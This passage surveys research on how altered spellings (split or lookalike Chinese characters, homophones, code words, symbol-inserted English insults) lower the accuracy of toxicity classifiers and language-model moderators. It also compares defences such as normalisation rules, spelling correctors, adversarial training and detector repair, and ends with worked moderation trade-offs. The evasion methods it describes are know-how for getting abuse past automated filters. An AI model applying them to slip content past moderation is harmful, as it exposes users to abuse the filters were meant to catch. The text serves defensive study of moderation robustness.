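People had little trouble reading the altered characters. Two annotators saw 572 altered forms one at a time, without the rest of the sentence, and named the original character in 99.13% of their answers. The figure is high partly because the team had already discarded alterations it found hard to read. The annotators identified every lookalike correctly, but the published percentages imply that lookalikes made up only about 5% of the tested forms, so the evidence for them is much weaker than for split characters. The test also did not include judgments of whole altered comments.

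### Key words and background

Wang and colleagues marked the key words in each comment, the words that determine its label, such as an insult or the name of a group. They could then alter only the key words, only the rest, or both. For a fairer comparison, they also used a smaller set of 157 comments in which the key words and the rest had the same number of alterable characters.

Altering the key words reduced accuracy about twice as much as altering the background did. The difference hardly changed when the team adjusted for the share of characters altered. The earlier tests of Perspective on English comments also suggested that altering key words has the larger effect.

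But the words around the insult also mattered. Altering the whole comment raised the share of missed harmful comments by 12.5 percentage points, while altering only one part raised it by about 3 on average. The model can probably use readable words around a disguised insult to work out what it says, and it needs that context less when the insult itself is readable.

### Differences between models, prompts and images

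These results are for the 157 comments, given as text with a prompt that did not mention disguised writing, and with both key words and background altered:

| Model | Correct on unaltered text | Kept: characters split | Kept: lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 95% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 69% | 88% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 86% | 67% |
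| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68% | 84% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 83% | 67% |
| Intern-S2 Preview | 57% | 82% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65% | 71% | 48% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61% | 68% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 64% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 63% | 63% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 66% | 52% | 43% |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate on unaltered text but lost a third of its correct decisions when the text contained lookalikes. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost less than a tenth. Size does not explain the ranking, since Intern-S1-Pro has about a trillion parameters and kept far fewer of its correct decisions than Intern-S2 Preview, which has 35 billion. Each percentage in the last two columns is based on roughly 90 to 110 decisions, so sampling error can reach about 10 points either way, and small gaps between models mean little.

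Warning the models that the text might be disguised helped only slightly. Averaged over all 12 models and the three choices of what to alter, the warning raised the share of correct decisions kept from 83.6% to 84.6% for split characters and from 76.2% to 77.6% for lookalikes. The two Intern models gained more when everything was altered, going from 67% to 78% for split characters and from 55% to 63% for lookalikes. With a longer prompt that added examples of altered characters, they kept 72% and 60%, less than with the warning alone.

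Ten of the models also accept images, and Wang and colleagues showed them pictures of the same comments. With the ordinary prompt, these models kept 78.1% of correct decisions on split characters and 80.7% on lookalikes. Lookalikes were harder than split characters only in text. In a picture, カ still resembles 力, but in text the two have unrelated code numbers.

### Reading, recovering and judging

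Each model had to copy the text exactly, recover the author's intended message, summarise the meaning and choose a label. Wang and colleagues compared the copy with the supplied text and the recovered message with the original. They counted a reading error if the copy's similarity score fell below 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a recovery error if the message's score fell below 0.70. If both passed but the label was wrong, they counted a judging error. They also repeated the analysis with looser and stricter limits.

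| First error | Share of altered cases | Range with other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the characters | 24.8% | 16.7–33.8% |
| Recovering the message | 12.0% | 9.6–14.6% |
| Judging the message | 32.8% | 26.5–38.9% |
| No error | 30.4% | 25.1–34.8% |

In one recovery error, GPT-5.5 replaced a term for transgender women with an unrelated phrase and labelled a hostile comment benign.

Judging errors are the largest group, but many of them are probably unrelated to the alterations, since the models also mislabelled about half of the unaltered cases. The paper doesn't give the same breakdown for the unaltered cases.

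Reading errors are also hard to interpret, because a model can make one and still choose the right label. The models chose the right label in about 45% of altered cases, but only 30% of cases had no error at any step. That leaves 15% in which the label was right but the copy or the recovered message was wrong. Some of these copies may have been counted as wrong because the model rejoined 力口 into 加, which would suggest that it had understood the text.

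### Decisions that change without any alteration

About a quarter of the models' correct decisions were no longer correct after the alterations, but some might have changed even if the text had not been altered. A language model can give different answers to an identical prompt, even at a temperature of 0, where it should always pick the most probable next unit of text. Wang and colleagues used this setting wherever a model offered it, but they do not report how often decisions changed when the text stayed the same.

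The reported percentages suggest that the team ran the unaltered texts twice, once as a baseline for split characters and once for lookalikes, because several models' figures fit only if the two runs had different numbers of correct answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash apparently labelled 103 of the 157 unaltered comments correctly in one run and 109 in the other, and GPT-5.4 mini 104 and 100. If so, at least six of DeepSeek V4 Flash's 157 decisions, or about 4%, changed between runs on identical text. The real share is probably higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

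Other studies have also found that language models used as judges can give different judgments on identical input. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeated verdicts differed 2.8% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini at a temperature of 0. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models mark the same Thai law essays repeatedly. Claude 4.6 Opus gave practically the same marks each time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro did not.

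Neither of those tasks was moderation, but *BELLS-O* (2026) tested moderation systems and ran most of them five times on the same inputs. Across 45 configurations, the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.74 percentage points. Total accuracy can stay that steady while individual decisions change, so this result doesn't provide the missing baseline.

Random changes in a model's decisions lower the share of correct decisions kept, but they have little effect on the difference in error rates because they affect altered and unaltered text equally. The increases of 6.1 points in missed harmful comments and 4.7 points in false alarms are therefore better estimates of the alterations' effect than the loss of 24.3% of correct decisions. The baseline rate of random changes must also vary by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview kept 98% of its correct decisions on fully split text, so few of them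 could have changed at random.

### Disguising Chinese words by sound

Chinese writers can also replace a character with another that sounds the same, or write only the first letter of each character's romanised spelling. These initials can be ambiguous, since "SR" could stand for *sha ren* ("kill someone") or *sheng ri* ("birthday").

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, altered the toxic words in about 2,500 sentences in eight ways and tested nine language models. About 28% of the characters changed on average, and four native speakers helped to remove sentences that had become hard to read. These are the shares of toxic sentences that four of the models caught with a Chinese prompt:

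| Alteration | o3-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 81% | 83% | 91% |
| Same-sounding characters | 49% | 49% | 39% | 68% |
| First letters | 57% | 56% | 42% | 79% |
| Characters split | 67% | 74% | 56% | 83% |
| Similar-looking characters | 68% | 67% | 60% | 86% |
| Traditional characters | 92% | 94% | 82% | 95% |

Disguises based on sound caused larger losses than those based on shape, so *SinoGlyphBench* may have left out some of the hardest cases. The losses were also larger than in that test, although the models were older and the alterations always changed the toxic words.

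GPT-4o caught more toxic sentences in traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, than in the original simplified ones. Unusual characters may have made it more likely to flag a sentence, whatever the meaning. Yang and colleagues altered only toxic sentences, so their test can't distinguish this effect from understanding. An extra experiment suggests that the effect can be strong. After further training on ten altered examples, GPT-4o-mini caught at least 95% of the toxic sentences under three kinds of alteration, but it also flagged 31% of harmless sentences, up from 3%. Native speakers found that it often misinterpreted the disguised words in sentences it had labelled correctly.

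The language of the prompt mattered more for altered text than for unaltered text. Switching from a Chinese prompt to an English one lowered GPT-4o's detection rate from 81% to 77% on unaltered sentences, and from an average of 73% to 44% on altered ones.

### English misspellings and code words

There seems to be no published matched-pair test of large language models on toxic English comments with altered spelling. The closest is by Fillies and colleagues, who used COVID-19 misinformation. They wrote 20 false statements of 10 to 15 words each and checked that GPT-4o recognised them as misinformation. GPT-4o also picked the six words in each statement that mattered most to its decision. A researcher then altered between one and five words, starting with the most important, in seven ways. Seven models each classified the resulting 700 statements three times, and the majority answer counted.

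GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the statements when five words had unfamiliar spellings, such as digits in place of letters. But it missed 80% of the statements when they contained four code words.

The team also asked the models to reconstruct the original words, as a stand-in for human understanding. For each kind of alteration, they estimated how many altered words it takes before GPT-4o-mini fails half the time:

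| Alteration | Detection falls to half | Reconstruction falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| Respelled as an unfamiliar word | more than 5 words | more than 5 words |
| Respelled by sound ("Kovit") | more than 5 words | more than 5 words |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Respelled as another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Code word | 2.7 | 0.8 |

The other models showed much the same pattern. In all seven, code words halved detection with the fewest changes, and in six, unfamiliar spellings never halved it within the range tested. Fillies and colleagues conclude that the kind of alteration matters more than the choice of model. Substitutions such as "3" for "e" follow well-known conventions, and a phonetic spelling is close to an ordinary mistake, so neither is very difficult for the models.

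The estimates come from an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. If a writer alters d words, the share of readers who still understand the message is roughly

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β))),

where β is the number of altered words at which half of the readers understand it and α sets how steeply understanding falls around that point. Detection, D(d), follows a similar curve with its own values. For code words and GPT-4o-mini, a midpoint of 2.7 and a steepness of 1.48 give detection rates of 93% with one code word, 74% with two, 39% with three and 13% with four. The last figure is a little below the 20% that the model actually detected. The paper's comparison of all seven models gives a midpoint of 3.7 for the same case, which fits that result less well.

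As in the earlier calculation of reach, the message reaches a share U(d) × (1 − D(d)) of its possible readers. If readers and the detector fail at the same rate, this share cannot exceed 25%, however many words the writer alters. The maximum rises only if readers can cope with more alteration than the detector can. With a steepness of 1.5 and a gap of two altered words between the midpoints, for example, it is 67%.

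The experiment cannot show whether such a gap exists, because that depends on human readers and none took part. GPT-4o-mini reconstructed only about 40% of the words when a statement contained a single code word, but members of a group that uses the code would understand it at once. The reconstruction curve therefore shows the limits of a model rather than those of human readers. It also fits misspellings poorly, because the models' ability to reconstruct them showed little orderly decline.

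The focus on misinformation also limits how widely the results apply. Detecting misinformation requires recognising that a claim is false, and a code word can turn the claim into a different one. Detecting an insult may not require checking facts. Each percentage is based on only 20 statements, so a single statement changes it by 5 percentage points.

### Whether the Chinese results apply to alphabetic scripts

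Korean offers a partial answer because its syllable blocks consist of letters. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences using rules based on disguised text from travel and map sites. The rules include substituting similar sounds, lookalike characters or foreign scripts, reordering syllables, and adding symbols. Each altered sentence combines two to four rules.

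People undid these disguises far better than models did. Three native speakers restored 500 sentences with an average score of 82 out of 100 on chrF, which measures matching character sequences. GPT-4.1 scored 42 on the neutral test sentences, or 53 with five examples in its prompt. The gap resembles the one in Chinese, but restoring a sentence is harder than labelling it, because a model may recognise an insult without recovering every word around it.

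The Korean evidence on detection comes mainly from smaller classifiers. One classifier trained on ordinary sentences had an F1 of 91.9 on unaltered text and 70.0 on altered text. Lee and colleagues also report that small classifiers trained on altered sentences came close to GPT-4.1 or beat it at detecting disguised toxicity. GPT-4.1's size therefore gave it no clear advantage, though the comparison doesn't measure how many of its correct decisions the alterations changed.

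Added symbols and emojis caused the most errors in one of the classifiers, but a language model trained to restore the original text removed them almost perfectly. When the model made mistakes on other disguises, it usually wrote fluent Korean with a meaning the original text did not have.

Recent work on toxic English text also concentrates on smaller classifiers. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) altered 3,000 tweets and found that wrong, missing and extra characters hurt the performance of two classifiers more than deleted words, abbreviations or slang did. Large language models probably handle such errors better. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) tested several of them and found that they could match unconventional spellings to their standard forms.

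The size of the Chinese losses is therefore not a good estimate for English. Misspelling "idiot" as "idiiot" keeps all the original letters, even if a subword model splits them differently, whereas splitting a Chinese character removes the original character. English misspellings are also common in training data. The closest English counterpart to the Chinese alterations is probably a word with lookalike letters from another alphabet, and English results for ordinary typos may not hold for such words.

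A direct test would alter both toxic and harmless English comments, score the unaltered ones at least twice, and have people label the altered versions. It would also need newer models than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, because the 12 models in the Chinese test differed widely.

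## Experiments on defences

A site whose detector misses misspelled insults can clean up comments before scoring them, train the detector on misspelled text, or modify the detector after training. Each defence can also reduce accuracy on ordinary comments, so a useful test measures accuracy on both altered and unaltered text.

### Reversing disguises by rule

A program can reverse some ways of disguising text because they follow simple patterns. In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues at New York University and Facebook (now Meta) studied engagement bait, Facebook's term for posts that ask for likes and shares. They listed ten kinds of alteration and wrote two rules that deal with five of them.

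One rule removes the extra characters from words whose letters alternate with a repeated space or symbol, such as "l.i.k.e". The other uses a table of lookalikes to turn unusual characters into ordinary letters. The table also covers 38 combinations of symbols, such as "/\" for "A".

For the other five kinds, they built word embeddings from spelling. They compared each word with about 385 reference words, measuring similarity as the length of the shorter word divided by the edit distance. "Idiiot" and "idiot" are one edit apart, and the shorter word has five letters, so their similarity is 5. A small network then turned each word's list of similarities into an embedding. Words with similar spellings have similar lists, so a typo should change the embedding only a little.

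They tested several classifiers on 5,000 posts, before and after a program altered every word of three or more letters in one of the ten ways. FastText, one of the methods they compared, builds a word's embedding from its character n-grams. These are the AUC-ROC scores:

| Classifier | Unaltered posts | Altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| FastText | 0.790 | 0.635 |
| FastText with the two rules | 0.792 | 0.751 |
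| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| BERT with the two rules | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| Spelling-based embeddings with the two rules | 0.704 | 0.673 |

The rules recovered three-quarters of the score FastText had lost on altered posts, without lowering its score on unaltered ones. The spelling-based embeddings had the smallest drop, but FastText with the rules scored higher on both altered and unaltered posts. Training FastText's embeddings on a set of posts, half of them altered, helped much less than the rules, with a score of 0.649 on altered posts.

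The rules did well partly because, in half of the cases, the program had made exactly the alterations they reverse. The first rule acts only if the inserted character appears at least twice, so it would leave "id.iot" unchanged, even though single dots were among the edits that lowered Perspective's scores most in 2018. Lookalike tables can also damage harmless text. This one turns "()" into "o", so the programming command "print()" would become "printo".

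### Guessing the intended word

Ordinary misspellings follow no fixed pattern, so rules can't correct them. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained a network to read a misspelled sentence and predict the correct form of every word. A separate classifier then reads the corrected sentence.

The network receives the first letter of each word, the last letter, and a count of each letter in between. This input leaves out the order of the middle letters, so it is the same for "idoit" and "idiot". The network uses the neighbouring words to choose between real words with the same input, such as "there" and "three".

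The network recognises 10,000 words from film reviews. When it can't identify a word, it can pass the word on unchanged, replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or send it to a second network that recognises 78,000 words. The last option worked best, with 6.9 errors per 100 words when the researchers had misspelled nearly every longer word. The best free spell checker they found made 11.2 errors per 100 words.

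They then tested BERT on judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. A search tried every allowed edit to the inner letters of a review's longer words until one changed the decision. BERT was right on 90.3% of unaltered reviews but on only 45.8% when the search could make one edit per review. The word-recognition network raised this to 75%. It also did much better than training BERT on altered reviews:

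| Edit allowed (one per review) | BERT trained on altered reviews | BERT with word recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Two letters swapped | 69.2% | 88.3% |
| Letter removed | 63.6% | 81.1% |
| Letter added | 50.0% | 78.0% |

Letter swaps did the least harm to the defended classifier, as expected with a network that ignores the order of a word's inner letters. Jezabek and Singh (2022) note in *MockingBERT* that correcting text before classifying it lowers accuracy on unaltered text, because the classifier never sees the original wording.

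Pruthi and colleagues also found that character-level and subword classifiers were more vulnerable to these edits, which were chosen by search, than a word-level classifier. Gröndahl and colleagues found the opposite with rule-based edits. The difference probably comes from the search. An attacker who may remove or swap the inner letters of "idiot" can produce "iiot", "idot", "idit", "iidot" and "idoit". A word-level model turns all five into "unknown", so they all have the same effect. A character-level model receives five different inputs, any of which might change its decision.

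A system's sensitivity is the share of altered versions that produce different inputs. In this example it is 1/5 for the word-level model and 5/5 for the character-level one. A corrector should therefore make few errors and produce few different outputs, but these aims can conflict. Replacing every unidentified word with "a" leaves an attacker fewer different outputs to exploit, but it raised the error rate from 6.9 to 10.6 per 100 words.

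### When correction creates an insult

A corrector can also introduce an insult the writer never used. If its word list contains "cretin" but not "Cretan" (somebody from Crete), it may change "My neighbour is Cretan" to "My neighbour is cretin" because the two words differ by only one letter. The detector then flags a harmless comment. Surnames, place names and foreign words are especially at risk because word lists often leave them out.

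Some correctors favour common words, which makes them more likely to turn a harmless rare word into an insult on a site with a lot of abuse. RobEn, the system by Jones and colleagues that replaces words with codes, treats a string that isn't on its word list as a typo of the most frequent word it could have come from. If it learned word frequencies from abusive comments, insults would be among the frequent words. A longer word list would protect more rare words but also give the corrector more wrong words to choose from. Bhalerao and colleagues count 26 English words that are one letter away from "like", including the names Mike and Pike and an ethnic slur.

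The opposite mistake happens when a disguised insult is itself a real word. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) gives the example of "duck", which can stand for a swear word or mean a bird. A corrector that leaves real words alone will miss the swear word, while one that always changes "duck" will cause comments about birds to be flagged. A corrector can tell which meaning is intended only from the rest of the sentence.

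The tests on film reviews and engagement bait can't show how often correction causes false alarms in moderation, but even a low rate would matter. Suppose a site receives 100,000 comments, including 5,000 toxic ones, 100 of which are disguised. A corrector that exposes half of the disguised comments catches 50 more. If it also creates an insult in one of every 1,000 of the 95,000 harmless comments, it adds 95 false alarms.

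Mou, Ye and Lee (2020), in *SWE2*, avoided correction for this reason. Their detector finds the word most likely to be hateful and analyses its letters, its pronunciation and the words around it. It classified 97.5% of messages correctly when they were unaltered, and 96.7% after a program had misspelled a word in half of them. The program altered the same kind of word that the detector is designed to examine, which may have made the test easier.

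### Training on altered text

Training a detector on misspelled comments avoids having to guess a single correct word for each misspelling. Training on a mix of misspellings had already helped translation models, and training on altered copies had restored much of the performance that Gröndahl's classifiers lost. Kurita and colleagues tested this approach on several toxicity detectors, using an attack that needs no access to the detector.

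Researchers used 1.8 million labelled comments to make a list of 50,000 words associated with toxicity. A program then altered the listed words in a separate set of Wikipedia comments by scrambling their inner letters, substituting lookalikes from other alphabets, or replacing them with similarly spelled words. It also copied harmless phrases from each comment and added them to the end. Ten people rated 200 comments in either the original or the altered version, and the alterations did not significantly lower the toxicity ratings.

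They also built a detector around a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore altered words. The autoencoder reads the letters of each word and uses the rest of the sentence as context, so it can learn to treat "duck" differently in different sentences. It passes the detector its internal representation of the text rather than a corrected sentence.

The table gives recall on the Wikipedia comments:

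| Detector | Unaltered | Altered | Altered, after training on altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (words) | 82.2% | 34.4% | 63.2% |
| FastText (character n-grams) | 90.2% | 48.5% | 64.3% |
| ELMo (characters) | 88.7% | 56.9% | 69.6% |
| BERT (subwords) | 91.4% | 60.4% | 76.5% |
| Denoising autoencoder (characters) | 89.4% | 59.7% | 73.3% |

The simple edits cut FastText's recall nearly in half and the word-level detector's by more than half. Character input gave no clear protection, since ELMo lost about as much of its recall as BERT. Training on altered text helped every detector, but none recovered completely.

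The training also made BERT slightly worse on unaltered comments. Its recall hardly changed, at 90.4%, but its F1 fell from 0.685 to 0.653. These scores imply that BERT wrongly flagged about 86 harmless comments for every 100 toxic ones in the test, up from about 75.

Kurita and colleagues also tested the two kinds of alteration separately, on detectors without the extra training. When toxic comments contained only misspellings, the autoencoder caught 64.2% of them and BERT caught 60.8%. When they contained only added harmless words, the figures were 81.0% and 88.2%. Restoring misspelled words doesn't help with added words, which are already spelled correctly. Averaging the two detectors' scores combined some of their strengths, and after training on altered text, the pair caught 79.9% of toxic comments with both kinds of alteration.

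This training used the same word list and the same kinds of edit as the test. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues at Amazon Web Services tried a harder test in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2023). They wrote an attack that replaces words with synonyms or changes their characters until the detector labels a toxic text harmless. They used it on BERT detectors trained to sort tweets into hateful, offensive and harmless. After each round of training, they ran the attack again on the new detector to look for remaining weaknesses.

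| Training | Attack succeeds | F1 on unaltered tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tweets only | 72.2% | 0.730 |
| Ordinary tweets and this attack's edits | 11.2% | 0.738 |
| Ordinary tweets and five other attacks' edits | 6.1% | 0.685 |

The detector trained on five other attacks resisted this one best, but its average recall across the three classes also fell the most on unaltered tweets, from 0.71 to 0.64. Bespalov and colleagues suggest that this attack may share patterns with the other five, so the result doesn't show that the detector would resist an entirely new kind of edit.

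The experiment also provides little evidence about misspelling in particular. Before any extra training, the attack succeeded on 72.2% of tweets, and on 66.7% when limited to synonyms, so character edits contributed only 5.5 points. The improvement after training may therefore come mostly from better handling of synonyms.

### Repairing a trained detector

Retraining a large detector takes time and computing power, so some researchers change only part of it. MockingBERT, by Jezabek and Singh, replaces a subword model's tokenizer and embeddings with a network that reads single characters, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The network learns to turn misspelled text into the embeddings that the original model would have used for the correct spelling.

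Jezabek and Singh tested a defence that, unlike a corrector, doesn't have to choose one word, because an embedding can lie between those of two possible words. They used it with BERT on five sets of film and business reviews. It lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 0 to 5.2 points, compared with 4.8 to 15.6 points for RobEn.

A Transformer contains many attention heads, small components that each control how units of text influence one another. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) set the output of one head at a time to zero in a toxic content detector, then measured how it handled altered texts that had fooled it. If the detector improved, they counted that head as vulnerable.

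According to the revised version of their paper, switching off a single head raised accuracy on altered Jigsaw comments by 50.5 points for BERT and 70.4 points for RoBERTa. The attack altered the comments by replacing whole units of text with others that fitted the sentence, such as "observations" with "terms". None of the edits were misspellings, so the result is not evidence that the repair works on misspelled words such as "idiiot".

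They also compared switching off two heads with retraining on a mixture of ordinary and altered texts. They did this on the Jigsaw comments and on ToxiGen, the machine-written collection. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered text, then on altered text:

| Detector and texts | No defence | Two heads off | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9% / 0.0% | 94.7% / 66.0% | 88.7% / 65.8% |
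| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5% / 0.0% | 93.9% / 73.1% | 83.6% / 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% / 0.2% | 81.4% / 29.1% | 82.9% / 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% / 0.0% | 85.5% / 29.8% | 86.5% / 58.9% |

The undefended detectors score about zero because the altered texts are ones that had already fooled them.

On the Jigsaw comments, switching off the heads cost at most 0.6 points on unaltered text. However, only 7.9% of those comments were toxic, so a detector that called everything harmless would have been right 92.1% of the time. Furniturewala and Zubiaga repeated the test with different shares of toxic comments, and RoBERTa's results changed greatly:

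| Toxic share of the test | Accuracy lost on unaltered text | Accuracy gained on altered text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 points | 87.1 points |
| 50% | 19.5 points | 48.6 points |
| 90% | 36.9 points | 9.9 points |

Both columns follow an almost straight line. Extending the lines to a test with only toxic comments gives a loss of about 41 points on unaltered comments and almost no change on altered ones. The repair seems to have corrected false alarms on altered harmless comments while making the detector miss many more toxic ones. BERT's figures follow the same pattern, with a loss of about 21 points. For a site worried about hidden abuse, this repair would do more harm than good on toxic comments.

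Retraining worked better on ToxiGen, and it also slightly raised accuracy on unaltered text. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute this to the weakness being spread over many heads on ToxiGen, whereas on Jigsaw comments it was concentrated in one. Switching off one or two heads therefore left most of the weakness in place on ToxiGen, while retraining can adjust all the heads together. The share of toxic texts may also matter. ToxiGen is about half toxic, so a detector gains little there by leaning towards "harmless".

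The repaired BERT and RoBERTa detectors were tested only on texts designed to fool the original versions. No new search was run against the repaired detectors, and an attacker who could test comments on them might find others that evade detection.

### Learning new alterations as they appear

People can change their spelling faster than a site can rebuild its detector. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a BERT detector on nine kinds of alteration, one after another, to simulate new disguises appearing over time. Six change the characters in words. The other three abbreviate phrases, surround the comment with official-sounding text, or add distracting words.

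A detector that learns new disguises one after another tends to forget the earlier ones. ContiGuard keeps a few examples of each earlier kind and trains the detector to keep representing them the same way. A large language model also generates possible meanings for each comment and identifies parts that might be toxic, which the detector uses along with the text. A further step weakens features that don't help separate toxic comments from harmless ones.

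After all nine rounds, ContiGuard was far more accurate on altered text than the commercial services:

| Alteration | Perspective | OpenAI | ContiGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted ("i#dio!t") | 77% | 66% | 86% |
| Letters repeated | 65% | 52% | 87% |
| Letters swapped | 70% | 61% | 85% |
| Letters removed | 61% | 56% | 84% |
| Lookalikes ("id10t") | 65% | 51% | 90% |
| Letters masked ("id\*\*t") | 63% | 59% | 83% |
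| Phrases abbreviated | 51% | 51% | 81% |
| Official-sounding text added | 66% | 84% | 92% |
| Distracting words added | 64% | 81% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 63% | 86% |

The reported losses imply that ContiGuard classified about 89% of unaltered comments correctly and Perspective about 87%, so nearly all of ContiGuard's advantage was on altered text. ContiGuard had also been trained on 2,584 examples of each alteration in the table, while the commercial services had not.

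A better comparison is with other detectors trained on the same examples. A detector that learned the nine kinds of alteration one after another, without protection against forgetting, averaged 78.3% accuracy. One trained on all the available examples together reached 85.9%, close to ContiGuard's 86.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having examples of every alteration, and ContiGuard's main advantage is that it can add a new kind without storing all the old data. Without the language model's suggestions, ContiGuard's accuracy fell to 82.0%.

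Kang and colleagues also trained detectors on a single alteration and tested them on the other eight. Accuracy dropped on almost all of them, often to the level of guessing. Training a detector to recognise repeated letters may therefore not help it recognise lookalike characters.

ContiGuard also beat the best earlier result on NoisyHate, the collection of comments with people's real misspellings inserted. This gives it some support from spellings its designers did not invent, which most of the defences described here lack. Its accuracy on NoisyHate was higher when it trained on 20% to 60% of the artificial examples than on all of them. Kang and colleagues think this is because those examples are more extreme than the spellings people use.

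### Edits the defence was not built for

Most of these tests use the same kinds of edit that the defence was designed to handle, so they probably overstate how well it would work once people noticed it and changed their spelling. Jezabek and Singh measured the effect by letting a search add and remove spaces as well as change letters. The search could alter up to ten words in each film review and tried its edits on the defended classifier:

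| Classifier | Unaltered | Letter edits | Letter and space edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.0% | 60.6% | 58.6% |
| BERT with RobEn | 78.6% | 72.0% | 53.8% |
| BERT with MockingBERT, trained without space edits | 87.2% | 74.4% | 60.2% |
| BERT with MockingBERT, trained with space edits | 86.8% | 70.6% | 69.0% |

When the search could use spaces, which RobEn's rules don't cover, BERT was slightly less accurate with RobEn than without it. MockingBERT lost nearly all of its advantage unless its training had included edits with spaces. Including them lowered its accuracy on letter edits by about 4 points, which is close to the sampling error for the 500 reviews in the test. SWE2's high scores come from a test that left out added spaces.

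An attacker who knows the defence could choose an edit it doesn't cover, and the test with spaces comes close to this. Several other tests used a search to try edits on the defended system, but only edits from a fixed list. Even these limited searches can change how effective a defence appears. With Pruthi's word-recognition network, BERT kept an accuracy of 75% when the search could make one edit per review. In the six-task test by Jones and colleagues, which allowed one typo in every word, BERT with the same kind of corrector was right on only 35.3% of texts.

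That figure comes from a simple search, so a more thorough search could lower it. No search can lower RobEn's guaranteed average of 71.3% on the same tasks, even if the attacker knows how RobEn works. However, the guarantee covers only certain typos, and people posting comments have no reason to limit themselves to those.

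## What the findings mean for running a moderation system

This example uses assumed numbers to show how misspellings, and attempts to correct them, might affect a site's moderation. The site receives 1,000,000 comments, of which 20,000 are toxic. Its detector catches 90% of the toxic comments and misses the other 2,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of the toxic comments contain misspellings and that the detector catches only 45% of those. It misses 1,800 of the 18,000 toxic comments in ordinary spelling and 1,100 of the 2,000 misspelled ones, or 2,900 in total.

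A spelling corrector could regain at most 900 of these, by bringing recall on the misspelled comments back to 90%. But correctors also turn some harmless words into insults. If this one causes the detector to wrongly flag another 0.1% of the site's 980,000 harmless comments, the site gets 980 more false alarms.

| Assumed case | Toxic comments missed | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All toxic comments in ordinary spelling | 2,000 | – |
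| A tenth of them misspelled | 2,900 | – |
| A tenth misspelled, with a corrector that works as well as possible | 2,000 | 980 |

The result depends heavily on how common misspelled abuse is. If T comments are toxic, H are harmless, and a share s of the toxic ones is misspelled, the corrector regains at most T × s × (r − q) comments, where r is recall on ordinary spelling and q is recall on misspellings. It adds H × a false alarms, where a is the rise in the false-alarm rate. The two are equal when

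s = (H × a) / (T × (r − q)) = 980 / 9,000, or about 11%.

If only 2% of toxic comments are misspelled, the corrector recovers at most 180 of them and still adds 980 false alarms. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the real percentage, so a site has to sample its own comments to estimate it.

Real detectors can be much less accurate than the one in the example. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a toxicity classifier tested on 4,000 comments from the Civil Comments collection caught 196 toxic comments, missed 120 and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones. At those rates, the site in the example would miss about 7,600 toxic comments and wrongly flag about 31,000 harmless ones even if nobody misspelled anything. Such a site would probably gain more from a better detector than from a spelling corrector.

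### What happens to a flagged comment

If the site removes flagged comments automatically, 980 harmless comments disappear, at least until their writers appeal. If the detector instead sends flagged comments to a queue for moderators, the main drawback is the time moderators spend reading. At an assumed 30 seconds each, 980 comments take about eight hours. A queue doesn't help with the misspelled comments that the detector misses, because they never enter it.

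A site could score each comment both as written and after correction. It would remove a comment automatically only if the original scored above the threshold, and send it to a moderator if only the corrected version did. In the example, moderators would get up to 1,880 extra comments, about half of them toxic, and no comment would be removed because of a corrector's mistake alone.

Other sites warn people before they post, as the Perspective plugin for Discourse can do. A false alarm then delays the writer only briefly. But the warning also shows that the insult was detected, and a determined writer can change the spelling and try again, as some Roblox players did. Warnings therefore work better for people who might reconsider than for people trying to evade a filter, and the site still needs to check what people post.

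Large platforms differ widely in how much of their moderation they automate. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the moderation records that eight large platforms filed in the European Union for the second half of 2025. TikTok recorded mostly automated decisions and X almost entirely manual ones. X's records are hard to believe because it made most of these manual decisions almost instantly.

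### What reports and account history can catch

Readers can report a disguised insult that the detector missed, since they can usually still read it. But at least one person has to see it first, and in a group that welcomes the abuse, perhaps nobody will report it.

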